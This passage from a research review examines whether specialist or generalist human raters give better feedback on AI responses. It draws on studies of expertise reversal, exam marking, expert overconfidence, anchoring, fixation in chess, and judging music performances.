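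The pooled evidence also supports the claim that more guidance harms knowledgeable learners, on average. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. With more support, learners with little prior knowledge did better by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did worse by 0.428. The average knowledgeable learner with little support therefore outscored about two-thirds of the knowledgeable learners who had a lot of support.

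The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities. It also depends on the type of test. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), an experiment with 93 students learning statistics, the effect appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems but not when they only had to remember it. Knowledgeable people still need help if the task is hard enough. Kalyuga describes a chemistry simulation in which added pictures hindered the better-informed pupils when they had to consider two properties of a gas, but helped everyone when there were three.

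The "experts" in these experiments were mostly students and trainees who knew more than others in the same study. Kalyuga deliberately defines expertise narrowly, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. The effect might be stronger in a cardiologist with twenty years of practice, because her schemas are far more developed than those of a trainee after a few weeks, but she may also be better at skimming past what she doesn't need.

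### From lessons to rating guidelines

Suppose a guideline for rating answers about drug interactions explains what blood thinners do, shows three worked examples and asks for a score on each of twelve criteria. A generalist could hardly do the job without it, but a pharmacist may see within seconds that an answer is unsafe, and then has to turn that judgment into twelve scores and check it against the examples. If the mechanism carries over from learning to rating, this work takes attention she needs for the rest of the answer, and she could miss a second error there.

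The effect may be smaller in raters. The learners' tests measured what they had learned from the material, whereas a rater can keep the guideline open and doesn't need to remember it. Raters also read the worked examples once and then judge hundreds of answers, so any harm from the examples should fade. A long rubric is more likely to cause problems because the rater has to go through it again for every answer.

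Much of a rating guideline is new even to a specialist. A pharmacist knows that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together, but she can't know from her training whether the developer wants a chatbot to refuse such questions, how long its answers should be, or whether a missing warning is worse than a confusing one. The expertise reversal effect is therefore a reason to cut only the parts that teach specialists their own field. A single short guideline for everyone would probably be a mistake, and fitting guidelines to the rater is part of designing the rating procedure.

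Layout may matter too. In experiments that Kalyuga reviews, fifth-graders understood a text better when each difficult word had its definition printed directly above it, while university students did better with a separate glossary. Both versions included the definitions, but readers could easily ignore them only in the glossary.

*Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* extends the effect from learning to performance, which is somewhat closer to rating. In the sports experiments it reviews, novices performed well when they had to concentrate on their technique or on accuracy, but these conditions hampered experts, who did better when they had to be fast. Scoring by rubric similarly makes a specialist attend to steps she normally does without thinking. However, a movement in sport is very different from reading a legal memo, so the comparison only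 makes it plausible that a rubric would hamper a specialist.

### How experienced assessors process a performance

In *Workplace-based assessment*, Govaerts and colleagues (2011) studied how experienced and inexperienced raters judged medical trainees' performance in the clinical workplace. They analyzed what the raters said while forming their judgments.

The experienced raters offered more interpretations and fewer literal descriptions of what the trainee had done. To give an invented example, an inexperienced rater might say that the trainee asked four questions in a row without waiting for full answers, while an experienced one might say that the trainee was losing the patient's trust. Experienced raters also paid more attention to the specifics of the situation. The two groups differed in how long they took to form a picture of the trainee, and the difference depended on how complex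 the task was.

Their scores did not differ significantly, so a developer who collected only scores might have noticed nothing. The difference would show up if the developer asked for written reasons or used a rubric of small observable items, such as "mentions bleeding risk". Such a rubric requires the literal descriptions that experienced raters tend to leave out. Kalyuga notes that skipping intermediate steps is a typical sign of expertise, so a rubric that restores those steps may well slow specialists down. It may also make them more careful, and the clinic results don't show which effect is larger.

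The experience in question was in rating, so the study is more informative about veteran and new raters than about specialists and generalists. A physician who is new to rating chatbot answers could resemble either the veteran or the new raters.

### Teachers, graduates and newly trained markers

Exam boards face a similar choice of raters and have compared them on a larger scale. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006), in *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?*, recruited 57 people to mark a national English test for 14-year-olds in the UK: 17 English graduates with no teaching experience, 16 trainee teachers, 15 teachers who had never marked externally, and 9 experienced markers. All had the normal two days of training, practiced with feedback from a supervisor, and then marked the same 98 pupils' papers. Royal-Dawson and Baird compared their marks with the chief marker's.

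The table gives the average distance from the chief marker's mark, as a percentage of the marks available.

| Task | Graduates | Trainee teachers | Teachers | Experienced markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short reading questions | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| General writing task | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Shakespeare reading task | 11.6 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Shakespeare writing task | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 12.3 |

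No difference between the groups in these distances was statistically significant. Graduates and experienced markers also each placed pupils at the same overall level as the chief marker in 59 percent of cases.

Teaching experience did help markers put pupils in the right order on the two Shakespeare tasks. On the Shakespeare reading task, the graduates' marks had an average correlation of 0.78 with the chief marker's, compared with 0.86 for experienced markers. On the Shakespeare writing task, the figures were 0.74 and 0.80. Both differences were significant. Royal-Dawson and Baird found no significant difference on the short reading questions or the general writing task.

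The top row of the table is weak evidence for an expertise reversal. On the short questions, which had the tightest marking criteria, the experienced markers were further from the chief marker than any other group. But there were only nine of them, the gap is within the range of chance, and the teachers, who also knew the field well, came closest. Since every group received the same training and criteria, the experiment couldn't show whether the experienced markers would have done better with less guidance. Testing that would require randomly assigning both specialists and generalists to long and short guidelines.

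The chief marker's marks are also an imperfect standard. Royal-Dawson and Baird treat them as the true marks because the exam system has no higher authority. If experienced markers agree more with the chief marker on Shakespeare, they may be judging the essays better or may have learned the same conventions.

*A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (Attali, 2016) found an even smaller gap after much shorter training. People with little or no rating experience scored 20 essays and learned the correct score immediately after each one. This session was also an entrance test, and the 14 people who passed scored more essays. Attali compared them with 16 highly experienced raters. The two groups' scores had similar averages, spread, reliability and relationships with other measures.

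Attali's comparison excluded people who failed the entrance test, so it shows the combined effect of training and screening. A developer can train and screen generalists in the same way, but shouldn't expect the same result from those who have only read the instructions.

### When a tight rubric closes the gap

These marking studies support the view that it hardly matters who applies a rubric if it is precise enough. If so, specialists do no worse than generalists, contrary to much of the worry about them, and there is little reason to pay extra for them. Royal-Dawson and Baird cite earlier trials in which people without subject knowledge reliably marked selected chemistry questions and a French listening paper. Exam research also finds that examiners generally agree more on structured questions than on essays, according to *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker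 agreement*.

The view fits tasks for which someone can list nearly all acceptable answers in advance. Examples include checking whether a chatbot gave the right boiling point, cited a required statute or followed a word limit. Royal-Dawson and Baird propose that machines or trained people of any background can mark such items. They recommend people who know the subject when the marking criteria are necessarily vague, and teachers only if the item also depends heavily on the school curriculum.

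Their own results suggest that openness alone doesn't create a need for specialists. The general writing task was as open as the Shakespeare tasks, and the graduates marked it as reliably as the teachers did. The Shakespeare tasks probably differed because marking them took a sense of what pupils of that age had learned in class, which the criteria could not fully convey. Similarly, in AI feedback, an answer could satisfy every item on a medical rubric and still be one that a practicing physician would recognize as wrong for the patient.

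Some exam researchers think the gap is larger. *Inside assessment* (2019), from AQA, the board that sets about half of the GCSEs and A-levels taken in the UK, lists teaching experience, examining experience and level of education among the characteristics that affect marking reliability. In medical education, Sherbino's *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86* describes a long-running dispute over whether to use standardized scoring, which is more reliable but can direct attention to superficial features, or experts' overall judgment, which is open to bias. Walland (2022), in *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, reports similar objections to narrow, detailed mark schemes for English essays. In the alternatives she examines, judges compare or rank whole essays, much as RLHF raters compare whole answers.

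A tight rubric can also bring specialists' and generalists' scores together, either by lifting generalists to the specialists' level or by stopping specialists from using what they know. If a lawyer notices that an answer relies on an overturned ruling but no criterion covers this, her score will match the generalist's. The rubric is then only as good as the expertise of whoever wrote it. A shared rubric also doesn't guarantee agreement when its criteria leave room for judgment. Psychiatrists have used the same rubric and still disagreed.

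## Experiments on experts' confidence

Before submitting a score, a rater must decide whether she is sure enough to stop checking. A specialist can often stop sooner because she knows more, but this works only if she can tell when she is likely to be wrong. Psychologists have tested this ability in experts for decades, mostly with factual questions and forecasts, so applying their findings to people who rate a chatbot's answers is an inference.

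### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, distinguish three things that researchers had all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a rater who got 75 of 100 items right believes she got 90. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high relative to other people. Overprecision is being too certain that your estimate is close to the truth. On hard tasks people often overestimate their scores but wrongly think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they often do the reverse. Overprecision seems to be more persistent than the other two.

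Overprecision also harms ratings the most, because it affects each score as the rater gives it. Overestimation may lead a rater to accept work that is too hard for her, and overplacement may make her stubborn in discussion, but neither necessarily changes the score she gives on her own.

An overprecise rater skips checks. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment by Wood and Lynch in which people who knew a lot about a type of product learned less about a new allergy medicine than people who knew little. The more knowledgeable people acted as if they already knew what there was to know. When a cue indicated that the information was new, they paid attention and learned more than the others.

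Overprecision also leads to extreme scores. Suppose an answer deserves 9 out of 10 if its claim about a drug interaction is correct, and 1 if it isn't. The rater thinks the claim is correct, and on claims like this she is right 70 percent of the time. If she can't look it up, a score of 6.6 minimizes the expected squared error. If she feels 95 percent sure, the same calculation gives 8.6, which raises the expected squared error from 13.4 to 17.4. When raters only choose between two answers, they can't give an extreme score, so the harm comes from the skipped checks.

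When raters discuss their scores, they may give too much weight to the most confident person. Larrick and Feiler report that people's stated confidence is only weakly correlated with their performance. The most confident expert tends to be more accurate than the rest, but by much less than that confidence implies.

### Closer to the truth and just as overconfident

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals the same 40 questions. Half were about the university, such as what percentage of its students came from San Diego, and half were about the IT industry. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true value. The researchers told them to expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss the true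 value.

Each group was thus expert on half the questions and novice on the other half. This matters because the professionals were older and more often male than the students, so simply comparing the two groups would have mixed those differences with the effect of knowledge.

On the questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44 percent of the time and the novices' 41 percent, both far below 90 percent and not reliably different from each other. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which should have made the ranges contain it more often, but the ranges were also narrower, which offset that advantage.

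An invented example shows how an expert's smaller errors and narrower ranges cancel out. On ten questions, the midpoints of a novice's ranges miss the truth by 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40 percentage points. Her ranges extend 16 points to either side, so four of them contain the truth. An expert's midpoints miss by half as much, from 2 to 20 points, but her ranges extend only 8 points to either side, so four of hers contain the truth too. If her ranges were as wide as the novice's, eight would contain it. She would need 18 points on either side to reach the nine she claims.

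The canceling did not occur on the other half of the questions, which asked for quantities such as IBM's revenue. The experts were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were no narrower and contained the true value more often than the students' did (43 percent against 36). McKenzie and colleagues suspect this result is an exception, because the true values for the IT questions averaged 27 billion and students may have struggled to make their ranges wide enough for such large numbers. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

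In a second experiment, 136 other students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how the two groups had done. They correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges that were closer to the truth. But they expected those ranges to contain the truth 75 percent of the time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people might not learn otherwise because anyone can see at once whether a range is narrow enough to be useful, while it can take years to find out whether it was right.

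The effect of an expert's stated confidence depends largely on how a developer uses it. In the invented example, the expert's ranges are half as wide as the novice's and her errors are half as large, so a developer who weights the two by their stated precision will weight them correctly. The harm comes from taking the 90 percent literally, for instance by skipping a second review whenever a specialist says she is 90 percent sure.

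Other comparisons of experts and novices have mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of currency forecasts in which professionals made better point predictions than amateurs, but their ranges contained the true value no more often. In another, graduate students of finance were more overconfident about stock prices than undergraduates. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, however, experts were overconfident, but much less so than nonexperts. Participants gave 75 percent ranges for four outcomes, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the true values on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.82 and the nonexperts' 0.49.

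### Confidence in wrong answers

A rater can be well calibrated on average and still show no doubt when she is wrong. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident as the nonexperts in their wrong answers. According to a summary on the medical commentary site KevinMD, the experts' better calibration disappeared once Han and Dunning accounted for question difficulty.

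This could make a more accurate rater a worse source of data. In another invented example, a generalist gets 20 of 100 items wrong but is unsure about 15 of those, while a specialist gets 10 wrong but is unsure about only two. If a reliable second reviewer corrects every wrong item that the first rater marks as doubtful, the generalist's data still contains five errors and the specialist's contains eight.

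It is unclear whether real specialists differ from generalists this much. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, people who scored higher on a knowledge test were better at telling which of their answers were right. But *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* cites a study in which medical students learned more over ten semesters without getting better at this. Confidence is a weak signal of correctness in any case. In *Vox Peritorum*, Grüning and Krueger (2022) reanalyzed 6,270 judgments, some of them by dermatologists who looked at pictures of skin lesions. When people gave the most common answer, their average confidence was 79 percent if it was right and 73 percent if it was wrong.

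Generalists with a little training may be the worst judges of their own certainty. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* reports that, in a diagnostic task, people given a little relevant knowledge were more overconfident than those given none and those given a lot. Someone who has just read a ten-page guideline on drug interactions is in a similar position.

In related studies, researchers ask people whether they recognize made-up terms. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed to know more nonexistent financial concepts, whatever their actual knowledge. Warning participants that some of the terms were fictitious did not weaken the link. Making people feel more expert in geography led them to claim to know more places that don't exist.

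*Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), a later paper by the same team, combined 17 of their studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. Feeling like an expert made people claim to know more invented terms, but actual knowledge gave modest protection against this, especially to those who felt like experts.

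Language models sometimes cite court rulings or papers that don't exist, so it matters whether raters mistake invented citations for ones they know. A lawyer who knows the case law well should be somewhat less likely than a generalist to find an invented ruling familiar. The greater concern is a rater who knows less about the particular topic than her title suggests.

### Reputation and accuracy

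Recruiters often go by qualifications, experience and reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well these predict accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology. After brief introductions, the participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and one another to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, saw everyone's answers, discussed the differences and answered again in private.

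Participants agreed closely about who the best experts were. The correlation between how they rated themselves and how their peers rated them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups where most people had met only that day. Those with more years of experience got higher ratings. But a person's rating had no statistically significant correlation with the accuracy of their answers in any of the six workshops, before or after the discussion.

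Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a modest relationship between reputation and accuracy could easily have gone undetected. Pooling the six workshops gives a positive correlation of about 0.2, which would account for about 4 percent of the differences in accuracy. Reputation may therefore help predict accuracy, but far less than the experts believed.

Discussion improved the average accuracy in every workshop. Afterwards, the group's average answer was about as accurate as the best-regarded member's, or more so, except in one workshop where that member was slightly more accurate. This comparison favors the groups, because the best-regarded member's answers date from before the discussion. The procedure probably matters too, because everyone wrote down an answer before hearing anyone else's, and nobody had to agree at the end. An open discussion that has to produce one score gives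 a respected but mistaken expert more influence.

### How experts react to criticism

Kang and Kim (2022), in *The Fragility of Experts*, found that telling experts about their mistakes can increase their overconfidence. In their laboratory experiments, baseball fans and nonfans predicted the outcomes of pitches they saw on video, and experienced investors and students judged the prospects of start-up companies. Participants then received negative feedback and made more predictions.

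| Group | Overly precise judgments before criticism | After criticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 16.3% | 27.1% |
| Novices | 22.4% | 13.2% |

*Expertise as a Liability*, a summary by Kim's university, Rutgers, reports that the experts started out less overprecise than the novices but ended up about twice as likely to be overprecise. Kang and Kim think that criticism threatens people's sense of themselves as experts, and that they respond by showing more certainty. Consistent with this, criticism from other experts or from actual results increased overprecision, while criticism from novices did not, and the effect was smaller when participants wrote a short text about their own values beforehand.

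However, CUHK Business School's *When Experts Become Liabilities* points out that every participant got the same negative feedback regardless of performance. Some experts who had done well may simply have been frustrated or stopped trying. They also couldn't learn from the criticism, since it didn't identify which of their predictions were wrong.

Kang and Kim also looked at real decisions. Chief financial officers were 26 percent more likely to make an overly precise forecast of the stock market after it had done worse than they had predicted. Baseball umpires seemed to become more certain in their calls after ejecting a player or coach. The forecasts are better evidence because a wrong forecast is a mistake, whereas an umpire may eject someone after a correct call. Neither dataset includes novices, so neither shows that experts react worse than other people.

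These results are a reason for labeling projects to take care in how they tell specialists about mistakes. That feedback is still worth giving, because some of the best-calibrated experts get it every day.

### When experience makes confidence reliable

When weather forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time, according to a 1977 study that Larrick and Feiler cite. Experienced bridge players are also close to perfectly calibrated. Clinical psychologists and political commentators, by contrast, have often predicted little better than novices. Larrick and Feiler write that researchers have largely agreed on the reason since the 1990s: experience produces sound judgment if the task is predictable and people get prompt, accurate feedback. They cite a 1992 paper by James Shanteau and a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from opposing traditions,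 one skeptical of experts' intuition and the other impressed by it.

A task is predictable if the available information reliably points to the right answer. The same expert may face both predictable and unpredictable tasks. A financial analyst can estimate what a company's shares should be worth today, but changes in the price are close to random, so analysts can learn little from experience about predicting them. Human behavior is often hard to predict too. Chicago Booth Review's *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better* (2017) describes a study in which 208 academics who study decision-making forecast which incentives would make people work hardest at a keyboard task. By several measures, they did no better than students and other nonexperts.

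Feedback can fail even when a task is predictable. An emergency physician sees how a patient responds in the first hours but often not what happens later, and the patients who come back are not a typical sample. A manager learns how the people she hired performed but not how the applicants she rejected would have.

The table applies both tests to some common rating tasks. The entries are rough judgments from the nature of the work, not measurements.

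| Rating task | Is the right answer predictable? | Does the specialist's usual work give prompt, accurate feedback? | How far to trust her confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does this code pass its tests? | Yes | Yes, if she runs it | Far |
| Is this drug dose correct? | Yes | Partly, since harmless errors may go unnoticed | Fairly far |
| Is this diagnosis right? | Often | Sometimes, if a test or biopsy follows | Depends on the condition |
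| Will a patient understand this answer? | Largely | Seldom, since confused patients may not say so | Not very far |
| Would this argument win in court? | Partly | Late, and only if the case is decided | Not very far |
| Will this business plan succeed? | Hardly | After years, and mixed with luck | Very little |

The first row assumes that the programmer runs the code. If she judges AI-written assertions just by reading them, she gets no feedback.

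Rating AI responses also differs from a specialist's usual work. A physician may have learned from thousands of patients how far to trust her diagnoses, but not how often she misses errors in a chatbot's fluent writing. Rating more responses won't teach her when to doubt herself if the project never tells her which of her ratings were wrong. A developer can give raters that feedback, and measure their calibration, by including items whose correct rating is known.

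### Confidence carried into a neighboring field

Rating tasks sometimes fall outside a specialist's field, and she may not notice when they do. Larrick and Feiler warn that experts who don't know where their expertise ends can remain confident even when they are no longer accurate. Mars (2026) builds a theory around this problem in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*. "Transitive expert error" occurs when an expert applies sound reasoning from her own field to a problem that looks similar but has different causes.

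Suppose a pet owner asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a cat, and the chatbot scales a child's dose down by weight. A physician who treats people would find both the vocabulary and the method familiar. But cats can't break the drug down properly, and even a small dose can kill one. A generalist who doesn't know how to calculate a dose might look it up and quickly find the warning.

Mars proposes two mechanisms: experts give too much weight to surface similarities, such as shared terms, and overlook causal differences; and their confidence and authority persist outside their field, because the problem feels familiar and other people continue to defer to them. Thinking harder may not help, since the expert would still be using the tools of the wrong field. Mars expects the error to be worst when the two fields share a vocabulary, when people want an answer at once, and when feedback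 comes late. A paid rating task can easily meet all three conditions.

As Mars states, the paper offers an argument and no new data. Its main case is the 2008 financial crisis, in which analysts trained in physics and mathematics had used models from those fields to price financial risk. Unlike particles, traders change their behavior in response to models of the market. The example fits the theory, but Mars chose it after the fact, and it includes no novices who judged the same risks better. Novices would not have built those models, but they might still have mispriced the risk.

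Mars's central prediction is that experts will do worse outside their field than people with no relevant training, which is a much stronger claim than saying they are overconfident there. McKenzie and colleagues tested people outside their own field, but their study doesn't test this prediction, because knowing the IT industry doesn't give anyone a misleading theory about a university's students. A proper test would give physicians and careful generalists the same set of veterinary answers, some with errors that look wrong only to someone who knows animals, and compare how many errors each group catches and how confident each is in the flawed answers it misses.

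## Experiments on familiar cues and shifted standards

Specialists can often judge an answer quickly because they recognize familiar features in it. A physician who has seen thousands of prescriptions can spot a dangerous dose without calculating, because she has often seen the same features in other dangerous prescriptions. Such judgments are usually right, but they go wrong when the features no longer indicate quality, or when the specialist's standard comes from work very unlike the work she is rating. Psychologists have studied these failures in chess players, estate agents, lawyers, fingerprint examiners and musicians. Most of the experiments show experts making the same mistakes as other people or losing some of their advantage, and only a few show them doing worse than people who know less.

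### How a useful cue stops working

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a lawyer reviews memos from junior colleagues, half of which are legally sound. Ninety percent of the sound memos and 30 percent of the unsound ones have carefully formatted citations, so a memo with such citations is sound 75 percent of the time. After some years, the lawyer trusts these memos more without thinking about why. A chatbot, however, formats nearly all its citations carefully, including those to cases that don't exist. If half of its memos are sound, a carefully formatted one is sound only about 50 percent of the time, but the lawyer still feels 75 percent sure. A generalist who never learned to rely on formatting would not make this mistake. Writing experts who recognize AI prose by its stock phrases face a similar problem when a developer fine-tunes a model to avoid those phrases.

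Relying on a cue is different from anchoring. The lawyer draws a conclusion from a feature of the memo, and that conclusion used to be reasonable. In anchoring, a person's estimate shifts toward a number they saw beforehand, even if the number is irrelevant. Background information, such as who wrote the memo, can also sway a judgment, but it is neither a feature of the work nor an initial number.

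### Fixation on a known solution

Chess is well suited to studying familiar patterns because players' ratings measure their skill precisely. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave 34 strong players a position with two ways to win. One was the "smothered mate," a five-move sequence that young players learn early. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the three-move win. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

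| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the shorter win when both were possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
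| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

With the smothered mate on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. The familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill. In an ordinary game, a player that much weaker has almost no chance of winning. A second experiment used more typical positions and asked for the best move instead of the shortest win, and the drop was about the same.

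All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, though usually for only about ten seconds. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić and colleagues (2008) tracked players' eyes during this search. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the one they already had. According to a later review by the same researchers, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, the first idea directs attention to whatever fits it, so the player finds more support for it and little against it. Even once the smothered mate was no longer possible, players who had seen it took 78 seconds to find the shorter win, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had not.

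Twelve other experts who saw both solutions predicted that 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but no Candidate Master did. Someone who manages specialist raters could easily overestimate them in the same way.

A pharmacist comparing two chatbot answers might spot a well-known drug interaction error in answer A, keep thinking about it while she reads answer B, and choose B without noticing a rarer and more serious error there. A generalist checking every claim in both answers against a reference work might catch the error in B. The chess players had to think of the better solution themselves, but a rater has both answers in front of her, which may make it easier to put her first idea aside.

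The chess results also don't show that experts do worse than weaker players. Bilalić and colleagues gave the two-solution position to some players below Candidate Master, and all of them missed the shorter win too. Among the experts, the strongest were the least likely to miss it. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) compared 17 experts with 17 club players. When a familiar-looking move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, none of the experts did. Specialists may therefore be more likely to settle for a familiar, merely adequate answer than to approve a plainly bad one.

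Bilalić and colleagues cite a few studies in which knowledge did more harm. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word puzzle when the clues suggested a misleading baseball term. When researchers changed the deeper rules of bridge, expert players had more trouble adapting than novices, although they still played better overall. Waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication found the opposite. Bilalić and colleagues object that these tasks were outside the experts' own fields. Judging a chatbot's writing is also partly outside a specialist's usual work, so the objection is less reassuring for AI feedback.

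### Numbers that pull an estimate

In 1987, Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students visit a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information except the listing price, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. Agents who saw the lowest price valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at $75,190. A common measure of anchoring divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the starting values. This was 41 percent for agents ($7,379 / $18,000) and 48 percent for students. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found stronger anchoring in both groups, but again less among agents (67 percent) than among students (86 percent).

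Real estate agents may be less aware than other people of how a listing price influences them. In a similar experiment described by interest.co.nz, 81 percent of agents said the listing price had not affected their estimate, compared with 63 percent of people outside the trade.

A listing price contains some information about a house's value, so taking it into account isn't necessarily a mistake. Englich and colleagues (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, used numbers that could not be informative. In one of their studies, legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled dice to determine how many months in prison the prosecutor would demand. The dice were loaded, so the total was always three or nine. Those who rolled a three gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled a nine gave about eight. Englich and colleagues found that expertise and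 experience did not reduce the effect, and that a high number brought incriminating arguments to mind more easily, which suggests why a professional may see the sentence as the product of her own reasoning.

In AI feedback, the starting value could be an automatic grader's score or another rater's. These studies suggest that specialists would be pulled toward it about as much as generalists, or somewhat less. The effect may also be smaller when the starting value comes from a colleague. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant industrial site and showed some of them an anonymous expert's earlier estimate. These appraisers' valuations moved toward the estimate, but not by a statistically significant amount.

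Even a weak pull toward a score seen beforehand can mislead a developer who measures agreement. If two specialists both see a score of 8 before they rate an answer, their scores will tend to be closer together than if they had worked independently. The agreement statistic then rises without any gain in accuracy.

### Context from outside the evidence

Fingerprint examiners decide whether two prints come from the same finger, and nothing about the rest of the case should affect that decision. In a 2006 study, the psychologist Itiel Dror, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match about five years earlier. The examiners didn't know they had seen the prints before. The researchers told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and to ignore this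 information. Only one examiner still called the pair a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide.

The study used only five participants and a very suggestive story. Dror and Charlton then tested six examiners on eight pairs each, again taken from the examiners' own past cases. Half of the pairs came with more ordinary background information, such as a statement that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions when they had this information and 2 of 24 when they had none. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The two changes made without the information also show that examiners are sometimes inconsistent even when nobody is misleading them.

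Both studies show that people with long experience of a task can still be swayed by things other than the evidence. Neither included novices, so neither shows that experts are more easily swayed. A specialist who knows that an answer came from a model with a poor reputation might find more fault with it, which is a reason to hide the model's name from raters.

### Judging musicians by sight

In a 2013 study, Tsay asked people to pick the winners of classical music competitions from six-second clips of the top three finalists. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026), in *When eyes outvote ears*, give her results in detail. Two of the experiments assigned each person to one type of clip:

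| Participants | Sound only | Silent video | Video with sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 185 people with little or no classical experience | 28.8% | 46.4% | 35.4% |
| 103 professional musicians | 25.7% | 47.0% | 29.5% |

The musicians were no better than the novices at picking winners, and the sound seemed to make both groups less accurate. This looks like a case of experts relying on the wrong cue. Musicians have good reason to judge a performance by how it sounds, but six seconds of sound may reveal very little about which of three excellent players will win.

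The result is less clear than it seems, because the experiment counted a choice as correct if it matched the original jury's decision. The jury had seen the players as well as heard them. If movement and facial expression had influenced the jury, people watching a silent video could predict its decision without being good judges of music. The musicians might have been right about who played best and still scored low.

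The choice of clips matters too. *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) repeated the experiment with nearly all of Tsay's clips and found the same pattern, although people who watched silent video were right only 38.7 percent of the time. When people chose between two finalists in different clips, those who watched silent video were right 51.1 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A third experiment paired winners with players eliminated in earlier rounds. People who heard the music now chose the winner 68.4 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for those who saw only silent video.

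Later studies are also divided. *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* found that 96 novices who watched silent clips of ensembles were right 35 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Vogt and colleagues used longer clips of violinists playing the same passage from similar camera angles, and their 104 participants did better with silent video (50.5 percent) than with sound alone (35.1 percent) or both (38.0 percent). Professional violinists and violists chose better from sound than people who had never played either instrument, but only six professionals took part.

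One study, by Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025), does suggest that specialists can do worse than people with related experience. It used clips from Japanese brass band competitions. According to Vogt and colleagues, musicians who did not play in brass bands picked the successful band from silent video 49.5 percent of the time, whereas brass band players did no better than chance with any type of clip. Again, the standard was the official result, so the players may have disagreed with the judges rather than judged badly.

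The most plausible reading, from a commentary in The Conversation, is that people may rely on looks when a choice is hard but still judge most music by its sound. For AI feedback, this would mean that layout and tone influence raters, including specialists, most when two answers are almost equally good. This complicates the formal models' advice to give accurate raters pairs of nearly equal quality. Those pairs are the most informative if a rater's errors are random, but they may also be the ones on which irrelevant features sway her most.

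### Standards set by strong work

An expert can also misjudge because she is used to excellence. According to adaptation-level theory, people are best at telling apart things that are close to the level they are used to. Someone who has just come in from bright sunlight, for example, has trouble distinguishing shapes in a dim room. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, applied the theory to competition judges, who often get the job because they are skilled performers.

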